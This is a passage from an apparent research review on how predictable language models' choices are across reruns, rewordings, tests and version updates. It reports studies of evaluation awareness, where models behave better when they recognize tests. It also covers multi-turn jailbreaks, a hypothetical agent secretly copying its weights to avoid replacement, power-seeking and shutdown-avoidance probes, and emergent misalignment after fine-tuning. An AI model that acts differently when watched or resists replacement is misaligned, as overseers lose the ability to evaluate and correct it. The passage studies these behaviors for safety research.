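GPT-6 Luna on Azure was the least consistent of all fourteen. The ceiling is at least the accuracy of copying. It is at most the square root of that accuracy, because the square of the largest choice probability is one of the terms in the copying formula. For GPT-6 Luna, the ceiling was therefore between about 86% and 93%. Observers who saw a few runs of each prompt could have predicted the answers of all these models well, although for three of the five the text varied between runs on every prompt.

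The models changed the evidence they cited more often than they changed their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its answer on 11 prompts but quoted a different passage on 23. An observer who has to predict a model's reasons as well as its choice would therefore do worse than the table suggests.

The same model also behaved differently on different services. At temperature zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its text on 31 prompts through Anthropic's service but on only two through Amazon's. It changed its answer on four prompts through Anthropic's service and none through Amazon's, which is too small a difference to rule out chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same answer in all five runs of every prompt on each of two days, but one or two of its answers, depending on the service, differed between the days. Testing it on only one day would have missed this variation.

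Cutting down the models' reasoning didn't make them more predictable. Suzuki reduced it to a minimum in the eight deployments that allowed this, and the number of prompts with a changed answer rose in seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna on OpenAI's service, the number rose from 14 to 42. Atil and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more consistent, but they tested older models that did not reason before answering. In models trained to reason, the reasoning may vary in wording but usually reach the same conclusion.

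### Choices at higher temperatures

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question of a multiple-choice exam ten times at each of three temperatures, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They compared only the answer letters and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten matched. At a temperature of 0.3, three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were consistent on 53% to 79% of the questions, and three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 96% to 99%. At 1.0, the ranges fell to 11% to 50% for the small models and 87% to 98% for the larger ones.

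The test is slightly lenient. If a model gives its usual answer to a question 80% of the time, that question would still pass about 38% of the time. The models also had to answer within their first three tokens, without reasoning. Still, the results suggest that the highest possible prediction accuracy on such questions is much higher for larger models, even at the highest temperature tested.

A model that answers inconsistently can still have a stable total score. Llama 3 8B was consistent on only 11% of the questions at a temperature of 1.0, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points across the ten repetitions, because random variations on individual questions largely cancel out over an exam. An observer could therefore predict this model's exam score almost exactly but would often be wrong about its next answer.

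Models are probably more consistent on exam questions than on decisions about how to act, because exam questions have correct answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) studied one such decision, whether to refuse a harmful request. He gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures, and had another model classify each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The share of a request's responses that fall in the most common category is an estimate of the ceiling. Averaged over the requests and models, this share was 97.7% at temperature zero and 94.2% at temperature 1.0.

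The true ceilings are probably somewhat lower, because the most common category in a small sample tends to look more dominant than it is. With two options and a true choice rate of 60%, the more common option in a sample of five runs has an average share of about 70%. However, some of the variation came from the classifier rather than the models. Larsen found that classifier errors accounted for at least nine of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5 7B seemed to change its decision at temperature zero.

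The averages also combine requests that differ widely. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the runs at all four temperatures combined, the share was 99% for requests about self-harm and 57% for requests that appeared to concern copyrighted material. For one copyright request, the model refused twice, partly complied eleven times and fully complied seven times, so even the best possible prediction would be right only about 55% of the time. A high average ceiling can therefore come mostly from prompts on which the model almost always makes the same choice.

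### What a limited number of runs can miss

A choice that never appears in the sample may still be possible for the model. If a model makes a choice with probability r, the probability that the choice never appears in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for r gives the highest rate that the observer can't rule out with 95% confidence, which is about 3/n for large n. If the choice never appears in 100 runs, its rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 1,000 such runs, the limit falls to about 0.3%.

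The limit is much weaker for small samples. Ten identical runs rule out only rates of a different answer above about 26%, and five, as Suzuki notes of his own study, only rates above 45%. A zero in the table therefore means that he saw no change on any prompt, not that any particular answer is fixed. He can say more about the prompts as a group. If no answer changed on 70 prompts, at most about 4% of similar prompts would be expected to show a change in five runs.

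Missing a rare choice hardly affects accuracy. Suppose a model takes one box in all 100 runs that an observer samples. If the observer always predicts one box from then on, it will probably be right at least 97% of the time. But its prediction gap is zero, as it is for any observer that always makes the same prediction.

Rare choices matter more to developers, whose models may receive billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict behavior that a small test would miss. They estimated the probability of a behavior on each of many prompts, rather than extrapolating from repeated runs of one prompt. They then used the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of similar prompts.

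They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest score in a set of prompts rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger sets.

To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose the most extreme prompt in 100 produces the behavior 0.1% of the time, and the most extreme in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The logarithm of the probability has moved a third of the way to zero, from −6.9 to −4.6. The method assumes that it will move a third of the remaining way with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The most extreme prompt in 10,000 should then produce the behavior about 4.6% of the time, and the most extreme in 100,000 about 13% of the time.

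Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models by using up to 1,000 prompts to predict what they would find in 10,000 to 90,000. In one test, the prompts asked for instructions for making dangerous substances, and the behavior was a specific harmful sentence. Their forecasts of the sentence's highest probability on any prompt were wrong by an average factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Their method was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An underestimate would falsely reassure a developer.

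The method worked better when the behavior was a choice. Jones and colleagues used a model to help write 100,000 system prompts and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the misaligned action under any system prompt were off by five percentage points on average, against 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where the model had not favored the misaligned action under any of the tested prompts. There the average error was 14 points, against 18. Jones and colleagues caution that the questions were synthetic and that a model's answers to them may not reflect its behavior on open-ended tasks.

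For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the model, which outside observers of hosted models often can't do. They also tried a version that uses only samples, with 100 to 500 runs for each of 10,000 prompts on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability of harmful instructions would exceed one half. An outsider could use this version but would need at least a million runs. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source, so the results do not show how well the forecasts would hold if users started phrasing their requests differently.

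## How much do wording and context change a model's choice?

Observers often have to predict a model's choice on one prompt from samples of a slightly different one, and each version of a prompt has its own choice rate. A thousand runs of one version measure its rate to within about three percentage points, but the rate for a version nobody has run remains uncertain.

A change in wording matters most when the model was already close to evenly split between the options. Suppose a model answers with a single token, and a new wording lowers the score (logit) of option A by 1 relative to option B. If the model previously chose A 95% of the time, it now does so about 87% of the time, and A remains the best prediction. If it chose A 60% of the time, it now does so about 36% of the time, and the best prediction becomes B. Researchers call such a reversal a flip, and usually report the flip rate,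 the share of prompts on which the model's choice changes. Repeated runs of an unchanged prompt also disagree sometimes, so a flip rate means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

### Formatting and the order of the options

Sclar and colleagues drew attention to prompt formatting in 2023 by running the same tasks in many layouts. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites several studies in which meaningless changes to the input strongly affected models' responses, even after fine-tuning and in larger models. But much of this work measured accuracy on tasks with correct answers, and few recent studies measure how often layout alone reverses a decision.

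The permitted answers also matter. Tests of moral choice usually force a model to pick one of two actions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let models answer "Equal" or "Depends", and found that the gap between the preferences models state and those they reveal in their choices depends on details such as which answers are allowed. A model that would have answered "Depends" still has to pick an action in a forced choice, and an observer who sees only the pick could mistake it for a firm preference.

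The best recent evidence on option order comes from Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They asked 20 models from ten companies to choose between two tasks and then perform the one they chose, and they randomized which task came first. Several models had a large bias toward one position. Wang and colleagues separated this bias from the preference with a formula of the following form:

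P(choose the first task) = σ(β₁ − β₂ + α)

Here σ converts a score into a probability, β₁ and β₂ measure the model's preference for each task, and α measures its bias toward the first position. If α were 1 and the two preferences were equal, the model would pick whichever task came first 73% of the time. An observer who had sampled only one order would usually predict the wrong task after a swap. A bias of this size matters less when one task is strongly preferred. The gap between a model's most and least preferred types of question was typically large enough for the favorite to win 97% of the time without position bias. With α at 1, the favorite would win 99% of the time in first position and 92% in second.

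### Framing and paraphrase

Framing changes the emphasis of a description without changing its facts. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested framing on moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations, each with two possible decisions. A language model rewrote the scenarios in three ways. Value framing describes the situation in terms of one value, so that "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a post unsafe for people". Time framing presents one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant. Vivid framing makes one option more concrete, for example by changing "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

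Hwang and colleagues ran each version several times and compared the majority choices. As a baseline, they also measured flips under plain paraphrases. The table shows these baseline flips in brackets.

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

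Vivid language had no more effect than a paraphrase, but value framing roughly doubled the flip rate. The framing always favored the option the model had originally rejected, so the table shows how often someone trying to change the model's choice would succeed. A random change of emphasis would probably reverse fewer choices.

Paraphrasing flipped choices at a high rate for a change that preserves both facts and emphasis. Many of these flips probably occurred when the model was nearly tied between options. In about four-fifths of the cases where paraphrasing a value-framing scenario flipped Llama's choice, the probabilities of its options had changed only slightly.

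These are small models, the newest from 2024. Hwang and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-4o-mini was considerably more stable, but time framing reversed more than 60% of both models' decisions on one set of triage cases. Hwang and colleagues report an average flip rate of 86% for Llama 3.1 70B, more than twice that of any other open model they tested. That result would need to be replicated before anyone could conclude that larger models are easier to sway.

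Newer models appear to be much less sensitive to paraphrase. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three frontier models chose between two treatments, ten times for each version of a case. When the researchers reworded the patient's values at five levels of intensity, fewer than 9% of runs on average departed from the model's usual choice at any level, compared with 3% when the prompt stayed the same. The difference was not statistically significant, but a rate near 9% would be almost three times the baseline, so paraphrasing may still have a small effect. When the researchers reversed the patient's values, the choices changed sharply, as they should have.

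*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a similar result for choices about what to save first, such as a dog or a watercolor painting left out in the rain. Four models each answered paraphrases of 262 prompts four times, and none showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the living being first. However, these average rates could stay the same even if a paraphrase moved some choices toward the dog and others toward the painting. The clinical experiment is stronger evidence for predicting a particular choice because it compared runs case by case.

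### System prompts and earlier conversation

Hwang and colleagues tested whether a general instruction about values would make the three small models less sensitive to framing. Giving the instruction as a system prompt lowered the average flip rate from 28.6% to 20.8% for Llama and from 32.3% to 22.0% for Qwen, and barely changed Mistral's. Placing the same kind of instruction before or after the user's text changed the rates by between −5.4 and +2.1 points. An observer would therefore need to know an instruction's position as well as its content.

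Instructions can also make choices less predictable. When Hwang and colleagues tried prompts that other researchers use to make models more objective, the flip rates rose to between 51% and 53%, close to the 50% expected if the model chose randomly between two options each time. Hwang and colleagues explain that such prompts often shift the model's original decisions, in addition to any effect on its response to framing. Samples collected without the instruction would have helped little in predicting these models' choices with it.

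Earlier turns in a conversation can also change a model's choices. In Blandfort and Pawar's MMLU test, the user's objection makes the model abandon its answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite more extreme cases, in which attackers tried to overcome a model's refusals over several turns. One method that escalated gradually and referred back to the model's own replies succeeded in 56% of attacks on GPT-4, and a later one succeeded in over 80% on models such as GPT-4o within ten rounds. These were deliberate attacks on older models, so ordinary conversations should change choices less. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite evidence that models make mistakes more often when their earlier responses contain errors. A prediction based on a request alone can therefore fail when the request comes at the end of a long conversation.

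### From a questionnaire to an agent

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes a model's stated preferences, the principles it gives in reply to general questions, from its revealed preferences, the pattern of its decisions in concrete scenarios. But in most of these scenarios, the model only reads a description and picks an answer, and nothing happens as a result.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such questionnaires cannot show how the same model will behave as an agent. An agent runs inside a scaffold, software that feeds the model information, executes its commands and stores its notes. Inferring an agent's behavior from a questionnaire assumes that the model's responses carry over to its behavior inside a scaffold and that this behavior generalizes across real situations. They mainly dispute the first assumption.

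In one example, a questionnaire tells a model that it works at an AI company, that an email says its weights will be replaced tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent in that position would see messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files, and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, none of which would mention copying. To make the choice the questionnaire describes, the agent would have to realize what the email implies, think of copying itself, and carry out a series of commands, responding to the result of each.

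The two cases therefore differ in what the model reads, what it can do, how long it interacts with its surroundings, and how the scaffold organizes its reasoning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence for each difference, though some of it is about ability rather than choice. For example, with one scaffold, the share of o1-preview's solutions that beat the median human on a set of machine-learning tasks rose from 13.6% to 59.1%. The model might have the same preferences with or without the scaffold.

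Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that models can choose differently as agents than in chat, though they concede that it is preliminary and that the question remains open. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, though no one had tried to trick them. Kumar and colleagues reported similar results for agents that control a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training with human feedback to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

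The stability of clinical choices under rewording does not refute this argument, because those experiments compared one questionnaire with another. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing it by requiring models to perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the model chose between professional assignments and then began the work. Its preferences rarely formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and more capable models had fewer of them. This suggests that some choices reflect stable dispositions rather than an accident of phrasing. But the models picked from two described options, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would make the same choices during longer work.

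A model's behavior in one situation can be a poor guide to its behavior in a similar one. Blandfort and Pawar used a model to generate new scenarios from a description of each evaluation, then ran the target model on them to predict its behavior in the original. The predicted and actual rates had an average correlation of only 0.14. Giving the scenario generator the real test questions did not help (0.11). The method did better on an evaluation of agents behaving against their developers' or users' interests, where the correlation was 0.56, higher than for any of their other methods. Watching an agent in similar situations may be more informative than questioning it, although this rests on one of nine evaluations.

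### Tests that the model recognizes

Nearly all of an outside researcher's samples come from tests. If a model can recognize that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently in tests, these samples will misrepresent its choices in real use, however closely the researcher matches the wording.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and answered questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The paper scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three commercial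 developers, the newest model tested scored highest, so later models may do better still.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat these scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly. The test was also imperfect because the transcripts of real use came from different models. All the judges tended to rate conversations with Claude models as more like real use, so a model could score well partly by recognizing a style of writing.

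Models mention being tested far less often when nobody asks them about it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) ran six open-weight models three times on each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. A grader found any hint that the model was aware of being tested in at most 6.1% of a model's outputs, and explicit awareness in at most 0.2%. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the interaction as an evaluation in under 5% of their reasoning in every condition.

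Rates can be much higher for some models and tests. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and Anthropic reported that the share rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often voiced suspicion that it was being tested.

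A model can recognize a test without saying so, so how often models mention being tested is only a lower bound on how often they recognize it. An observer who sees only text can't rule out that a model recognized a test silently. Heidari and colleagues found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the activations of all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7, but the classifier's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test.

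Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Bharadwaj, in a post on the Alignment Forum, summarizes work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that found that newer open-weight models say they are being tested more often, and that this makes them look safer than they are.

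Both findings could be right if the effect depends on which kind of test the model's reasoning describes. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on prompts from a safety test. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the prompt as a test of its boundaries. Averaging over all mentions of a test could hide these differences.

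The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, including some associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This suggests that its good behavior depended partly on recognizing tests, although suppressing the features could also have had other effects.

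Suppose a model recognizes a share a of test prompts as tests, never mistakes real use for a test, and changes its choice rate by d points whenever it recognizes a test. Predicting its choice rate in real use from its rate in tests then gives an error of a × d points. If a is 6% and d is 46 points, the error is under three points, smaller than the effect of many paraphrases. If a is 80%, the same d gives an error of about 37 points. An observer who sees only the model's text can get only a lower bound on a, so they can't be sure the error is small.

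### Predicting without knowing the wording

Suppose a model playing Newcomb's problem takes one box in 95% of runs under wording A and in 60% under wording B. The two wordings are equally likely, and the observer doesn't know which will be used.

An observer who has sampled only wording A will predict one box and expect to be right 95% of the time. It will be right 77.5% of the time, the average of 95% under wording A and 60% under the other wording. More samples of wording A would make it more certain of the wrong figure. Sampling both wordings would correct its confidence, but its predictions would be no more accurate, because one box is still the best prediction.

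Knowing which wording will be used doesn't improve the observer's accuracy, because the model usually takes one box under both wordings. It would help only if the model's more common choice differed between them. For example, if the model took one box in 40% of runs under wording B, knowing the wording would raise the best possible accuracy from 67.5% to 77.5%.

The prediction gap is another matter, as the original rates of 95% and 60% show.

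| Observer | Accuracy | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts one box | 77.5% | 0 |
| Does not know the wording, copies one run of a random wording | 65.1% | 0 |
| Knows the wording, copies one run of it | 71.3% | 17.6 points |
| Knows the wording, predicts one box for A and both for B | 67.5% | 50.2 points |

An observer who doesn't know the wording can't achieve a gap, because its predictions are equally likely under both wordings. The last observer in the table has the largest gap. It predicts one box in 61.3% of runs where the model takes one box and in 11.1% of runs where the model takes both.

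## Do predictions hold after fine-tuning and model updates?

A record of a model's choices reflects the weights, instructions and server software that produced it. A company can change any of these without changing the model's name, so predictions based on an old record may describe a model that is no longer in use. Changes in a model's behavior over time are called behavior drift.

### How the model behind a name can change

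Companies usually give a new version a new name, but they can also send requests for the old name to a different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports that in January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. A company can also fine-tune a model further or rewrite its system prompt. Rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of the Grok chatbot on X three times in 2025.

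The way a company runs a model can also change its behavior. To cut costs, the company may quantize the model, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. Errors can also change how a model behaves. According to Chauvin and colleagues, faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

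In an early example of drift, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, as Cacioli (2026) recounts in *Beyond the Mean*.

### Detecting a change from outside

An observer who kept old samples can compare them with new ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so the test counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. If A is the average count over pairs of responses, the distance between the sets is:

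distance = A(old, old) + A(new, new) − 2 × A(old, new)

If the model has not changed, the average similarity within each set and across the two sets is about equal, and the distance is near zero. If it has changed, responses match better within each set than across the two. To see how large a distance chance alone would produce, the observer can shuffle the responses between the sets many times and recompute the distance each time. A distance larger than 95% of the shuffled ones indicates a change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

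Gao and colleagues tried this on open models with 25 prompts and ten samples per prompt. The median chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked version was 77.4%, though the test often missed the mildest form of quantization. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. The test could also detect fine-tuning from text on an unrelated subject. After Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 programming examples, the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time. *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares how psychological features of the language are distributed in the two samples.

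Chauvin and colleagues need far fewer samples because they look for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises the first token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%, and an observer would need several hundred thousand runs to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to over 99.99%, which a few runs can reveal. The observer would not see the update on a prompt where one token scores clearly higher than the rest.

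With five near-tied prompts and three new runs of each, the method distinguished even models fine-tuned for one step from unchanged ones, with an AUROC of 0.87. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, including the Mistral redirection. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) also reports detecting a single step of fine-tuning, but its method works only where the service reveals token probabilities.

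These sensitive methods are hard to apply to leading commercial models. Many don't accept a temperature of zero, as Suzuki found, and some hide the reasoning that contains their first tokens. The observer would have to fall back on tests like Gao and colleagues', or rerun the prompt of interest.

Detecting that a model has changed does not show whether a particular choice has changed. A prompt on which the model is nearly tied between answers reveals updates far too small to affect a choice it makes 95% of the time. To check the choice itself, an observer has to measure its rate again. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with 80% reliability takes about 200 runs before the update and 200 after it. A fall from 95% to 60% takes about 20 before and 20 after.

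### Stable scores and changed answers

A new model version can score about the same as the old one on an exam and still answer many of the questions differently. Cacioli asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 questions, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 8B, and Qwen3 8B scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5 7B. Cacioli counted a question as changed if its share of correct answers differed between the two models by more than sampling noise would explain.

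By this measure, accuracy changed on 21% of the questions for Llama and 28% for Qwen, with almost as many declines as improvements. The median change on these questions was 50 percentage points for Llama and 90 for Qwen, so Qwen typically went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong on a changed question, or the reverse. Cacioli shuffled the version labels and found that chance could explain the number of Qwen questions that got worse, but not the number that got better or either number for Llama.

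As with repeated runs of one model, the exam score was much easier to predict than the individual answers, since the two versions scored within three points of each other in both pairs. More choices may have changed than these figures show, because Cacioli recorded only whether each answer was correct and did not count switches from one wrong option to another.

Running each version once is a poor way to find what changed. In the Llama pair, comparing single runs at temperature zero missed 42% of the questions whose answers had reliably changed, and a quarter of the apparent differences were noise.

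Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether an observer could predict which questions a model would answer correctly before an update but incorrectly after it. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, the old model's low confidence in its answer predicted these errors fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.84 across five updates of small open models. An outsider could estimate this confidence by running the old model repeatedly. On math and programming tasks, the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.70, in some cases no better than guessing. Answers to these tasks depend on a long text, and Sheng and Lu suggest that a model can write such a text fluently and confidently but still be wrong.

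### The centipede game

Exam questions have correct answers, which limits how much the answers of successive model versions can differ. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, studied the centipede game, which has no correct answer. Two players take turns deciding whether to take or pass. The shared pot starts at 40 units and grows by 40 at each turn, for six turns. A player who takes ends the game with 75% of the pot and leaves 25% to the other. If nobody takes, the players get nothing in one variant and split the pot equally in the other.

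A self-interested player who expects the other player to be self-interested too should take on the first turn. Doing so earns 30 units, while passing to a partner who then takes earns 20, and the same comparison favors taking on every later turn. But both players earn much more if they pass for several turns.

Saponara and colleagues asked eight models what they would do at each turn, without letting them reason first, and read the probability of taking from the first token of the answer. They ran both variants of the game with two kinds of prompt, one that addressed the model as a participant and one that asked it to predict a human participant's choice. The models' choices depended much more on which model was playing than on the variant or the prompt. Most models were close to deterministic, so an observer could have predicted one well from samples of its choices.

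A record of a model's choices could become useless for predicting those of the next version. GPT-5.1 always passed when the game ended with an equal split. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, almost always took from the third turn onward. Predictions based on GPT-5.1's record would have been wrong about GPT-5.4 at each of the last four turns. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the newer model to be less eager to please, but they did not test this. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 were not among the three models, out of eight, that mostly failed a test of whether they understood the rules. The two versions might have differed less with reasoning turned on.

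Other studies find that choices change between versions, sometimes in a consistent direction. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compared models from seven families with their predecessors, such as Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Sonnet 4, and found the older ones more averse to risk. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that later GPT versions gambled more, were less averse to losses and made less noisy choices. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that newer versions of Llama and Qwen commit more strongly to one side of moral dilemmas. If this trend continues, each new version will be easier to predict from its own samples, because its noise ceiling is higher, but predictions based on the previous version's samples could be wrong by a wider margin.

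In an invented example, a model always makes the same choice on a given wording of Newcomb's problem, taking one box on half of the wordings and both boxes on the other half. An observer with a complete record of these choices has a prediction gap of 100 points. If an update reverses the choice on a fifth of the wordings of each kind, the gap falls to 60 points. If it reverses the choice on more than half of each kind, the gap becomes negative, and taking one box becomes evidence that the opaque box is empty.

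### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can change a model's choices in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and then asked it questions that weren't about programming. In some answers, it advised violence as a way to make money or called for the eradication of humanity. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

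How often misaligned answers appear depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found them 20% of the time on eight questions, but its researchers had chosen those questions after seeing that they drew interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They used 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had another model grade the completions. To separate the effect of insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning in general, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

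The researchers trained each open model twice, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. Three models became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with the other. With one seed, the copy of Llama 3.1 70B trained on insecure code scored 2.06 points below the copy trained on secure code on the grader's ten-point scale. With the other seed, it scored 0.99 points below, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who knew the model and the training data exactly still could not have predicted which result would occur.

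The amount of training also affects whether a model becomes misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 steps without becoming misaligned elsewhere, but its alignment scores fell sharply soon afterward. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

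Some training data produce emergent misalignment more readily than insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned models on medical, financial and sports data and gave them 168 prompts from other fields. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found that seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly affected it. Part of what researchers have measured may therefore come from the datasets and tests they used.

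The overall rate also doesn't show which choices have changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate sometimes misbehaved in very different ways. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may come from the random seed. But they cite an earlier study in which fine-tuning on insecure code made models more likely to seek control and violate privacy, while fine-tuning on incorrect advice made them more likely to recommend harmful actions.

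Someone with access to a model's internals may be able to predict some of these changes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers would be afterward. Someone who can only sample the model's behavior lacks this information and must sample again after fine-tuning. Training a model to predict its own choices may also change those choices, because that training is itself fine-tuning.

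Even strong emergent misalignment leaves most individual answers aligned. At the misalignment rates of 27% to 35% above, a forecaster who always predicted an aligned answer would still be right about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. But an observer who had estimated that rate at close to zero would be badly wrong.

### Forecasting a new version's behavior before release

A developer can run the new version before releasing it instead of relying on the old version's record. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for reasoning models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. GPT-5 then graded each response for 20 kinds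 of misbehavior, such as producing hateful content or lying about the results of a tool. The share of responses showing each kind was the forecast. After the release, the same graders measured the actual rates in the new model's conversations.

The study covers four releases and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They finalized their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They all work at OpenAI, which also built the graders.

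They first tested whether the simulation could predict if each kind of misbehavior would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing evaluation, which uses prompts that had caused misbehavior before and covers nine of the 20 kinds. Among the 13 cases in which the actual rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the existing evaluation in seven (54%). The advantage is clear but rests on few cases. Three of the existing evaluation's six misses concerned extremist content, where it recorded no failures for any version and so predicted no change. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing evaluation in 16.

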